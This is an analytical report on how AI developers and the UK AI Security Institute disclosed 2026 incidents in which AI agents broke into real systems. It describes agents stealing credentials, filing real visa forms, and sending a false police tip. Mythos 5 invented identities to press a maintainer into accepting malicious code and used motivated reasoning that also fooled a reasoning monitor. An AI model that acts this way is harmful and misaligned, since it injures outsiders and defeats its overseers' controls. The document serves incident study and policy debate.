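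An OpenAI spokesperson defended the company to CyberScoop by saying it had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report". This defence has considerable merit. OpenAI published embarrassing facts about its own staff, including the advice not to stop the test on 27 June. It called the incident a "warning shot", gave outsiders more data when they found theirs incomplete, and reported that it had delayed some training. But a long report on what happened doesn't answer questions about how OpenAI had classified the models beforehand, so Casar could reasonably regard a list of existing publications as a refusal to answer them.

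OpenAI had a better case for not publishing the logs. They contained working attacks and stolen credentials, and releasing them in full could have helped other attackers or harmed Hugging Face again. But OpenAI had already let three outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, so it could have offered congressional staff similar access in confidence, with Hugging Face's agreement where its data was involved.

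### Was it the breach or the disclosures?

The breach explains Casar and Hawley's distrust more simply than OpenAI's disclosures do, although both legislators asked for more information after OpenAI had published more. Congress would have questioned any company that noticed only afterwards that its agents had hacked another company, however it described the event.

One investigation was almost certainly not prompted by OpenAI's disclosures about the Hugging Face incident. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on 30 September that an official had confirmed an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, into several AI companies. According to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident. The disclosures may still have given the agency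 more to ask about.

The first congressional letter also fits the simpler explanation, since it was about containment and detection. OpenAI probably could not have avoided the letter by keeping quiet, because Hugging Face had made the attack public and already had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. For the same reason, OpenAI's admission on 21 July is only modest evidence of candour, although its speed counts in the company's favour.

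In early August lawmakers were mainly asking how OpenAI had lost control of its agents. In September they also complained that it had understated the incident, refused to release the logs and restricted its reviewers. The breach alone does not explain the added complaints, which came as the public record of the incident grew.

If OpenAI had published the full contents of its August report on 21 July, officials would still have been angry about the ignored warnings, because those were failures in how the company acted, not in how it disclosed the incident. Casar would still have wanted the logs. But he could not have complained that the incident was far larger than OpenAI had first disclosed, so that part of the distrust came from publishing in stages.

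OpenAI could hardly have published all of this by 21 July. Its investigation had only just begun, and even in August the reviewers needed a third visit to obtain most of the relevant transcripts. But its records already showed that staff had opened a security incident on 5 July over the same internal service, and had linked the alert of 27 June to the same kind of test. The announcement of 21 July mentioned neither. The managers who wrote it may not yet have made the connection, so the omission does not prove bad faith. They could still have said that they had not yet checked whether similar events had happened before July. The word "preliminary" alone did not tell readers this, and a clear warning would have reduced the loss of trust when later reports added to the account.

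Hawley's inquiry also had causes largely unrelated to how OpenAI reported the breach. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and Hawley cited that warning in his letter. He also asked who would be liable if agents attacked banks or utilities. He used the breach as an example in a larger argument about dangerous AI, and he would still have had reasons to make that argument if OpenAI had given a complete account in July.

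Hugging Face, which had suffered the attack, was publicly more forgiving than Congress. It investigated the breach with OpenAI, whose announcement of 21 July included a statement from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanking OpenAI for its collaboration. Unlike members of Congress, Hugging Face could compare OpenAI's claims with its own records. But it was also gaining access to OpenAI's restricted security programme and had a commercial interest in good relations, so its thanks are weak evidence that direct cooperation had preserved its trust.

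## A government tester publishes its findings: the UK AI Security Institute and Mythos 5

On 25 July 2026, four days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, AI agents in a test run by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began acting against real people and organisations. AISI published its findings on 4 August. They embarrassed both Anthropic, whose model Mythos 5 caused most of the trouble, and AISI, whose own controls had failed. Four weeks later Anthropic released its next Mythos model without letting AISI test it first. AISI can test unreleased models only with the developer's consent. The evidence points more towards American policy as the reason Anthropic withheld the model than towards Anthropic punishing AISI.

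### The July test

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran one challenge 122 times across seven models. They gave the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' hacking classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond its task and targeted real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions in total.

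Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the actions were part of one long attempt by Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Because these actions were so closely linked, comparing the number of runs in which each model overstepped is fairer than comparing the number of actions. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35.

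In some runs, AISI's instructions also mistakenly put part of the network needed for the solution off limits, which made the task harder than intended. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with these instructions. But agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake explains only part of the behaviour.

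### AISI's own failure

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days. The worst run lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was prevented only because a person was alert.

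AISI also admitted that nobody had watched the runs as they happened. It had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and had not reconsidered quickly enough as they improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had assumed that a model's training made such an instruction unnecessary. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* called the 35-page technical report "admirably thorough", but asked why AISI was still testing this way four days after OpenAI's announcement.

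AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised live monitoring, better test design and tighter controls on internet access. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most testing. iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that AISI had also searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour.

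AISI could hardly have kept the incident secret. The malicious code had been public, a member of the public had examined it, and AISI had to warn both GitHub, which hosted the code, and the people the agents had approached. Disclosing the incident was therefore only modest evidence of honesty. But within a week AISI also volunteered that the instructions had been faulty and that monitoring had been missing, which outsiders could not have found out on their own.

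The same report gave developers a reason to doubt AISI's competence. Developers lend AISI powerful models with safeguards removed, and it had failed to contain two of them. A developer that then became more cautious about lending models might be reacting to that failure rather than to its publication.

### The companies' replies

Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that Anthropic thanked AISI and stressed that the models had run under "deliberately permissive" conditions unlike those of any product it sold. Anthropic added that AISI's instructions had put no specific limits on how agents could use the internet. OpenAI likewise said that the tests did not reflect ordinary use. AISI had made the same point about the test conditions in its own report.

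This defence works better for GPT-5.6 Sol than for Mythos 5. According to iTnews, Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to selected partners without the classifiers built into Fable 5, so the test may have been closer to real use than Anthropic suggested in its reply. Removing the classifiers also doesn't explain why a model would try to deceive a stranger. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that by 31 August Anthropic had acknowledged that both the model's behaviour and security failures had contributed.

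In public, both companies stayed friendly towards AISI. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic as looking forward to "partnering with the UK AISI" on its investigation. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the field needed stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments. One could read that as mild criticism of AISI, though Anthropic's own tests had recently had similar accidents.

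### Why Mythos 5 attacked

In its August report, AISI left open whether Mythos 5 had known that its targets were real. The model had often described them in its written reasoning as characters in the exercise. AISI researchers spent the next months investigating and published the results on 23 October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

When a long run outgrows a model's memory, the software replaces the earlier record with a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly whether an attack would be acceptable.

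With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and fell outside the task. But even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, though its size depended on how the researchers worded the question.

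Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was himself an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Plenty of human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured carrying on with the attack, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task, but they stress that their evidence about its cause is indirect.

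Anthropic had reached a similar view of separate accidents in its own testing, saying on 30 July that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation as too strong, because it had relied on what the models wrote about themselves. Anthropic also found that software monitoring the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 accident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. AISI did not have to make such a correction in October, because in August it had said plainly what it did not yet know.

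### Have the newer models improved?

Anthropic published its own study of the AISI incident on the same day as AISI. Both found that Mythos 5 behaved worst and that newer Anthropic models did much better. The figures vary widely with the design of the test.

| Study | Test | Mythos 5 | Models compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September | Simulated exercise with no permitted solution; share of runs with a severely harmful action | About 80% | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
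| Anthropic, October | Replays of the AISI incident from one point; share that began the attack | 83% | Three other models: 0–13% |
| Järviniemi and colleagues, October | 100 simulated scenarios; share of runs that tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% | GPT-6 Astra: 32%; Opus 5: 1%; Mythos 5.1: 0.3%; Opus 5.5: 0% |

Kumari reports the figures for Anthropic's October study in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Mythos 5.1 scored about 30% on one test and 0.3% on another, so an official who saw only one score could badly misjudge the model.

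The two organisations disagree about why the newer models did better. Anthropic thinks changes in training probably helped. In September it reported that biased reasoning had declined over successive models, and that adding training exercises aimed at good behaviour reduced it on a separate test. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

AISI could not rule out that the newer models had noticed they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often.

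The newer models did tend to give better reasons for not attacking. They mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles. This favours Anthropic's explanation only slightly, because a model that identifies a task as a possible test would also be likely to give such reasons. Both explanations could also be true, since training on exercises that resemble tests could make a model better behaved and better at recognising tests.

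Anthropic also warned that results from simulations might not carry over to the real world, so the two organisations differ less than XenoSpectrum's contrast suggests. But Anthropic holds the evidence about training, and Järviniemi and colleagues write that they lacked the information to explain the behaviour with confidence. Officials must therefore still rely partly on Anthropic's word about whether it has fixed the problem.

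### Which models AISI could test

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved US organisations only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that AISI did not get the model beforehand, the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that the company had declined to submit the model.

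OpenAI, meanwhile, let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Then on 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official justified the request by saying "they're American companies", and said that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

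Two days before that report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that AISI would not receive the new models for testing until the US review was over. But by late October, AISI was publishing results for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. It had tested them with their hacking classifiers off and had read their full reasoning, which ordinary customers can't see. The two organisations had also agreed that a few researchers at each could study unredacted transcripts. Testing a model after its release helps AISI investigate an accident, but it comes too late to influence the release.

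### Retaliation or American policy?

The best evidence of a reaction to the August report is that OpenAI and Anthropic treated AISI differently. OpenAI, whose model had taken two of the 19 actions, gave AISI its next flagship, while Anthropic, whose model had taken 17, did not give AISI its next model. A US-only release had not previously prevented AISI from testing a model. According to eWeek, Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, yet AISI was testing it in July. Anthropic declined to tell reporters what had changed by September.

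AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave a less hostile explanation. In a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, he wrote that according to Anthropic "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". If so, Anthropic had not singled AISI out. De Zoete was repeating the company's claim, though, and he had reason to be tactful because AISI depends on Anthropic. His assurance that AISI was in daily contact with the company is weak evidence for the same reason. But if the claim about access was false, any foreign organisation with Mythos 5.1 could easily have exposed it.

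Anthropic's own announcement also supports the policy explanation. In it, the company said it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners as quickly as possible. The June order on foreign access had given Anthropic good reason to avoid surprising Washington on the issue. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times' reporting, adds that some British officials suspected an American request before Politico reported one, though they had no confirmation at the time.

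This explanation also has gaps. The request became public more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out, and Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with it. Also, if the policy covered every new frontier model, either US agencies finished testing Astra before AISI began or OpenAI did not follow the policy.

Security may also have been a factor. When Mythos 5.1 came out, AISI had paused its riskiest hacking tests, and Anthropic had paused some outside ones and set new requirements for partners that test models without safeguards. A company could reasonably wait until AISI had repaired its controls. That would be a reaction to the accident itself, and Anthropic might have done the same if AISI had reported it privately. But AISI was fit to test Astra in this period, and no one at Anthropic has publicly given security as the reason.

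American policy is the better-supported explanation. The reported request applied to both companies, an official on each side of the Atlantic confirmed or defended it, and Anthropic kept cooperating with AISI on the findings it would supposedly have resented. Some irritation at the August report may have made the request easier to accept, but there is no direct evidence of that.

### The tester's dilemma

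AISI has no legal power to demand an unreleased model, so if it publishes frank findings, the developer could refuse to let it test the next one. That risk can influence a report even if the developer makes no threat, as the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face breach admitted about their own report.

Staying silent would have harmed AISI more than publishing did. If a newspaper had revealed that AISI knew about agents deceiving real people and had said nothing, the public would have had little reason to believe its later assurances. The Decoder observes that critics who accuse AI companies of exaggerating dangers will find it harder to say the same of a government tester. AISI keeps that advantage only while people think it would also publish findings its partners dislike. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, backed AISI, telling The Indian Express that identifying and sharing such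 behaviour was "exactly what AISI was set up to do".

Developers also have some interest in a frank tester. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it cited AISI's attempts to defeat the safeguards, and such a citation reassures nobody if AISI is known to suppress bad results. But all the developers AISI tests share the benefit of its reputation over many years, while an embarrassing report hurts one company immediately. A company about to sell shares might well care more about avoiding that immediate harm.

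Since the September events, AISI has needed the consent of a second party. A British law could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain, which would weaken a developer's power to punish a harsh report. Such a law would have done little about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it in Britain. It also could not by itself override an American decision to restrict access.

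Losing access to a developer's models can make a tester more cautious even if the loss has nothing to do with its report, especially if nobody explains why. AISI's staff knew they had published damaging findings about Mythos 5 and had not been given its successor. If Anthropic had stated a reason in September, it would have helped them judge whether the two were connected. So far there is little sign that AISI has become more timid. In October, while it still depended on Anthropic for access, it publicly questioned whether the company's newer models were really better behaved.

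## Incidents that governments learned of late

AISI published its account a week after noticing its failed test. In four other cases that became known in 2026, developers' models had entered or misused real systems months before governments or the public heard about it.

Each wait consists of a detection delay and a reporting delay. The detection delay runs from the event until the company finds out, and a long one is a reason to doubt the company's competence. The reporting delay runs from then until the company tells the people affected. A company can keep quiet about an incident only during the reporting delay, so that delay bears more directly on honesty. Officials who complain about delay often add the two together. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, likewise argues that one incident starts several clocks.

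### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. A minister tabled these documents in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

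OpenAI found the breach while searching billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, and it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The detection delay was therefore at most 54 days and the reporting delay at least 29, which makes 83 days in all. (Counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email gives 84.)

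OpenAI sent the email to an address where the public can report security flaws. It wrote that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and had used it to read parts of internal files and create a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to personal information or login credentials, and offered a briefing. Staff at Services Australia first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

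Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). His own government had already held the email for two weeks. It had spent some of that time checking the facts, and the messages show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

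Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* mentions some doubt about whether the agent had hacked anything or merely read published information. OpenAI's email largely settles this, because it describes the agent running commands on the server, which reading published information would not involve. It is less clear whether the email was complete. Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự*, a Vietnamese article based on other press reports, says OpenAI confirmed that its model had retrieved authentication data, among other material. If that is right, the email understated the breach, but a third-hand report is weak evidence of that.

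### OpenAI's reasons for waiting

A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October, and he opened with an apology. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the chair, Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", and that Kwon conceded OpenAI should have told those affected "much sooner". He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that the situation was new to it.

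The dates don't support this well. On 20 July OpenAI had told Hugging Face about its own part in that attack within a day of finding the evidence, when it still understood very little. It had more reason to hurry then, because it needed Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials, but it was able to give notice on partial facts. The situation was also less new by 12 August. Two days earlier, Casar had asked OpenAI to count similar escapes over the past year. When the company published its long report on Hugging Face on 26 August, it had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks and had still not told Australia.

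The volume of work is a better excuse, although Kwon does not seem to have used it. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, and by October it was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records. A security team with that many cases has to delay some, but a flaw that lets anyone run commands on a government server should have been among the first it handled.

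Security can be a good reason to delay a public announcement, because attackers may read it before anyone has repaired the flaw, but it is also a reason to tell the system's owner sooner. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability five days after the email, so the flaw had presumably been open throughout the at least 29 days when OpenAI knew of it and the agency did not.

Kwon also had to explain why nobody had called a minister. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* quotes him saying that staff saw "a technical situation" and wanted to contact technical people. That is believable, and the address they used exists for reports of security flaws. But it normally receives tips from people who have noticed a flaw, and OpenAI's own agent had exploited this one. The choice of address explains why the email sat unread for a day and a half, but not the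 four weeks before OpenAI sent it.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify people even before it fully understood an incident. Kwon also said that OpenAI had begun monitoring training runs as they happened, with an alarm for forbidden internet use, and that the week before, it had told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. If so, OpenAI has shortened the delays in both detecting incidents and reporting them.

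He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. An evasive company could have said nothing and probably avoided detection, so by the earlier reasoning about Bayes' rule, the email is better evidence of honesty than OpenAI's admission in July, when Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server. Australian officials gave OpenAI little visible credit for the email. The government set up a taskforce, began reviewing its own systems and considered whether the breach had broken Australian law. It also considered compulsory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

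### One faulty test setup, two ways of disclosing it

Models from Anthropic and Google broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests run by Irregular, a security firm. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic announced its cases itself, and Google confirmed its cases seven weeks later, after a newspaper asked about them.

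According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began to review 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July, after OpenAI's admission of 21 July, and stopped all hacking tests that day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three affected organisations. It reached only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

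In one breach, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data, and it continued after recognising that the company was real. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

Anthropic reported the incidents three days after finding them, which is hard to fault, but they had gone undetected for about three months or more. Once the company looked, it needed only two days to find them in records that had existed all along. Anthropic presented its review as proactive, and it was in the sense that no victim had complained, but the company also credited OpenAI's disclosure with prompting it. Anthropic's post does not mention telling any government. Its count of incidents was also incomplete, since the company reported a fourth hacking incident in September.

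Google's three breaches happened in May. In one, Gemini was attacking a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and it guessed passwords until it got into the real company's system. In the other two, it used credentials it found in public repositories. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular says it notified all the developers concerned in late July. Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked, and confirmed the breaches on 18 September.

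Google argued that the breaches did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm, rather than citing incomplete facts or security, and compared them to a "bug bounty", according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to find flaws in its systems and pays them for their findings, but none of these three companies had invited Gemini. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google also said its safety checks had worked as intended. The model stopped each time it identified a system as real, and *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that it reportedly retrieved no information. Gemini behaved much better than Opus 4.7, but it had already broken in before it stopped,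 which was possible only because a barrier between the test and the internet had failed.

A company may reasonably decide not to tell the public about a harmless accident, but it has less excuse for not telling the companies whose systems its model entered. Google says that it contacted those companies, and a spokesperson told reporters that it had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google gave no dates for either and named no agency. If it did both in early August, it kept only the public waiting and its private conduct was about as good as Anthropic's, but its conduct was much worse if it waited until September.

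### Visa applications and a false tip

In October Anthropic reported another group of incidents. A model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. Anthropic's testing led to 20 visa applications this way, 19 in August 2025 and one in May 2026, according to the PJ Media opinion piece *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). Other press accounts give the same months but no years. All of the applications were incomplete, and the department processed none.

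According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. It briefed the White House and published a report the next day. The report did not name the agencies, and Anthropic said some of those affected had requested this. The public learned about the visa forms from the New York Times and a State Department official.

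The same report covered a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent through a website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. The model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description, but a spam filter stopped the message before it reached detectives. The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to police statements reported by PJ Media. The total delay of 81 days was almost the same as in Australia, but Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and only nine to report it. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. That complaint is fair, but it mostly concerns Anthropic's poor monitoring of its tests.

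Anthropic says it found these cases so late because it had searched for the worst ones first. Its July review covered hacking tests in which internet access should have been off. It later extended the search to tests that deliberately allowed internet access, and then to less serious behaviour. That order is sensible and explains why the review didn't reach these cases until September, but not why nobody noticed the visa forms or the tip when the models submitted them.

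The search order also does not explain the one to two and a half weeks between discovery and notice. Anthropic may have needed the time to check what its models had sent and to whom. But an incomplete visa application is easy to describe, and in July Anthropic took three days to give notice of more complicated breaches.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, then only days old, called the episode "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. It demanded that all AI companies report incidents immediately and warned that officials would not tolerate "delayed notification". The force acknowledged that Anthropic had made contact but gave the company no credit for doing so. It announced no penalty for Anthropic.

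### Did coming forward help?

The table gives delays for the earliest event in each case. Where a company gave only a month, the figure is a range.

| Case | Detection delay | Reporting delay to those affected | Who made it public | Known official response to this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | Australia's prime minister | Hearing, taskforce, legal review |
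| Hacking tests (Anthropic) | 12 to 16 weeks | 3 days | Anthropic | None |
| Hacking tests (Google) | 7 to 13 weeks | Not stated | The Wall Street Journal | None |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | 13 to 14 months, if the first filings date from August 2025 | 1 to 2½ weeks | Anthropic, then the press and the State Department | Public rebuke and a demand to all companies |

Self-disclosure does not appear to have earned leniency. OpenAI and Anthropic told governments about events that officials had not detected, and received a hearing and a rebuke. Google, which disclosed the least of the three, faced criticism in the press, but no government is known to have acted on the Gemini breaches in particular.

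The two tests run by Irregular are the closest comparison because they involved the same evaluator, the same fault and the same kind of victim. Anthropic's models did more damage than Google's. Anthropic disclosed the breaches fully and soon, while Google disclosed only after a reporter became involved. No official is known to have acted against either company over them. The FTC's inquiry into AI companies had begun before either disclosure. Candour may have spared Anthropic a harsher response, but Google's case doesn't support that idea, because Google was treated mildly too.

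Officials reacted strongly in the two cases that involved government websites and hardly at all in the two that involved private companies. Ownership of the systems explains this pattern better than harm, which does not track the response well. The visa forms did almost no harm, while Anthropic's July breaches exposed real data. However, the ownership explanation rests on the same four cases, and they differ in other ways. Australians were already wary of AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* cites an August survey in which 44% saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. Australians also cherish Medicare. In Washington, the new task force still had to establish its authority.

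The press exposed only one case, so nobody can estimate how governments generally treat exposed companies. Albanese would probably have been angrier if a journalist had found the Medicare breach first, but nobody can verify that.

The four cases are also unrepresentative. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of them not public and not known to have caused harm. Cases reach the news because they involve a government, a famous company or a good story, so the table would omit a notice that an agency received privately and welcomed. The hack that OpenAI reported to New South Wales within 48 hours might be a better test of the effect of delay, because it involves the same company and country as the Medicare case but a much faster notice. Another test might be to compare how long the 100 or more organisations that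 OpenAI has notified had waited with how they reacted.

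## Rules and incentives for reporting incidents

A developer whose model has broken into someone else's system has little to gain by telling officials if nobody else is likely to find out. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) analysed such decisions in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, an offender that cares only about cost reports itself when

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost of being found out.

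Suppose a developer finds such a break-in in its records, and that reporting it would cost $10 million in lawyers, staff time and lost business, while exposure by someone else would cost $40 million. Reporting costs less on average if the chance of discovery is above 25%. At 15%, staying silent costs $6 million on average, so the developer keeps quiet. A regulator could change that decision by lowering the cost of reporting below $6 million, raising the cost of exposure above about $67 million, or raising the chance of discovery above 25%.

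Lowering the cost of reporting can weaken the developer's reasons for preventing incidents. If a developer must pay $5 million when it reports a break-in, it has almost as much reason to prevent the next one as it would if it kept quiet. If reporting costs nothing, that reason disappears. Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to charge anyone who reports an incident slightly less than they could expect to pay by keeping quiet. This also saves the authority the expense of finding them.

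The chance of discovery varies greatly between AI incidents. Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, while Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach anyway, so either it cared about more than the harm to itself from reporting, or it thought the breach would become known, perhaps through an employee. The condition also assumes that the developer knows about the incident. If it must report every incident it finds, and each report harms it, the developer may be better off not searching old records.

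### Leniency in US environmental law

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered leniency for self-reporting since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a company can avoid the entire punitive part of a fine if it finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and repairs it. The company must also come forward before the agency or an outsider would probably have found the violation. If it meets all the conditions except the systematic checks, the EPA cuts the punitive part by 75%. In either case, the agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law.

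In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short studied the effects of this policy by comparing facilities that had reported their own violations with similar ones that had not, before and after the reports. Regulators shifted enforcement away from the facilities that had reported. Those facilities also improved their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that the shift was justified. Their earlier study, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, so leniency seems to have worked partly because companies expected someone to check.

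AI developers can take only limited comfort from this. The EPA regulates thousands of facilities under detailed rules, and its inspectors can enter a plant and measure its pollution. An official who scrutinises an AI company less after it files a report has no comparable way to check whether that was a mistake. Companies that report voluntarily may have been improving already, and comparing them with similar facilities can only partly correct for this. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) also found that the violations companies reported under the policy were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself. A programme that leads chemical plants to report late paperwork might not persuade an AI company to report something as serious as its agents escaping.

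### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the beginning of 2027, set a 72-hour deadline (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

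All three laws define a critical safety incident in essentially the same way. It must fall into one of four categories:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
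- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

Writing for the legal institute LawAI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) asked in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* whether the Hugging Face breach qualified for mandatory reporting. Nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought that OpenAI's agents might have deceived the company, since they got round its restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information. But the agents might instead have used every available means without hiding anything. The exception for tests arguably did not apply, because the test was designed to measure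 hacking ability, not to elicit an attack on a real company. The catastrophic risk requirement was the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in that injured nobody falls far short of causing 50 deaths.

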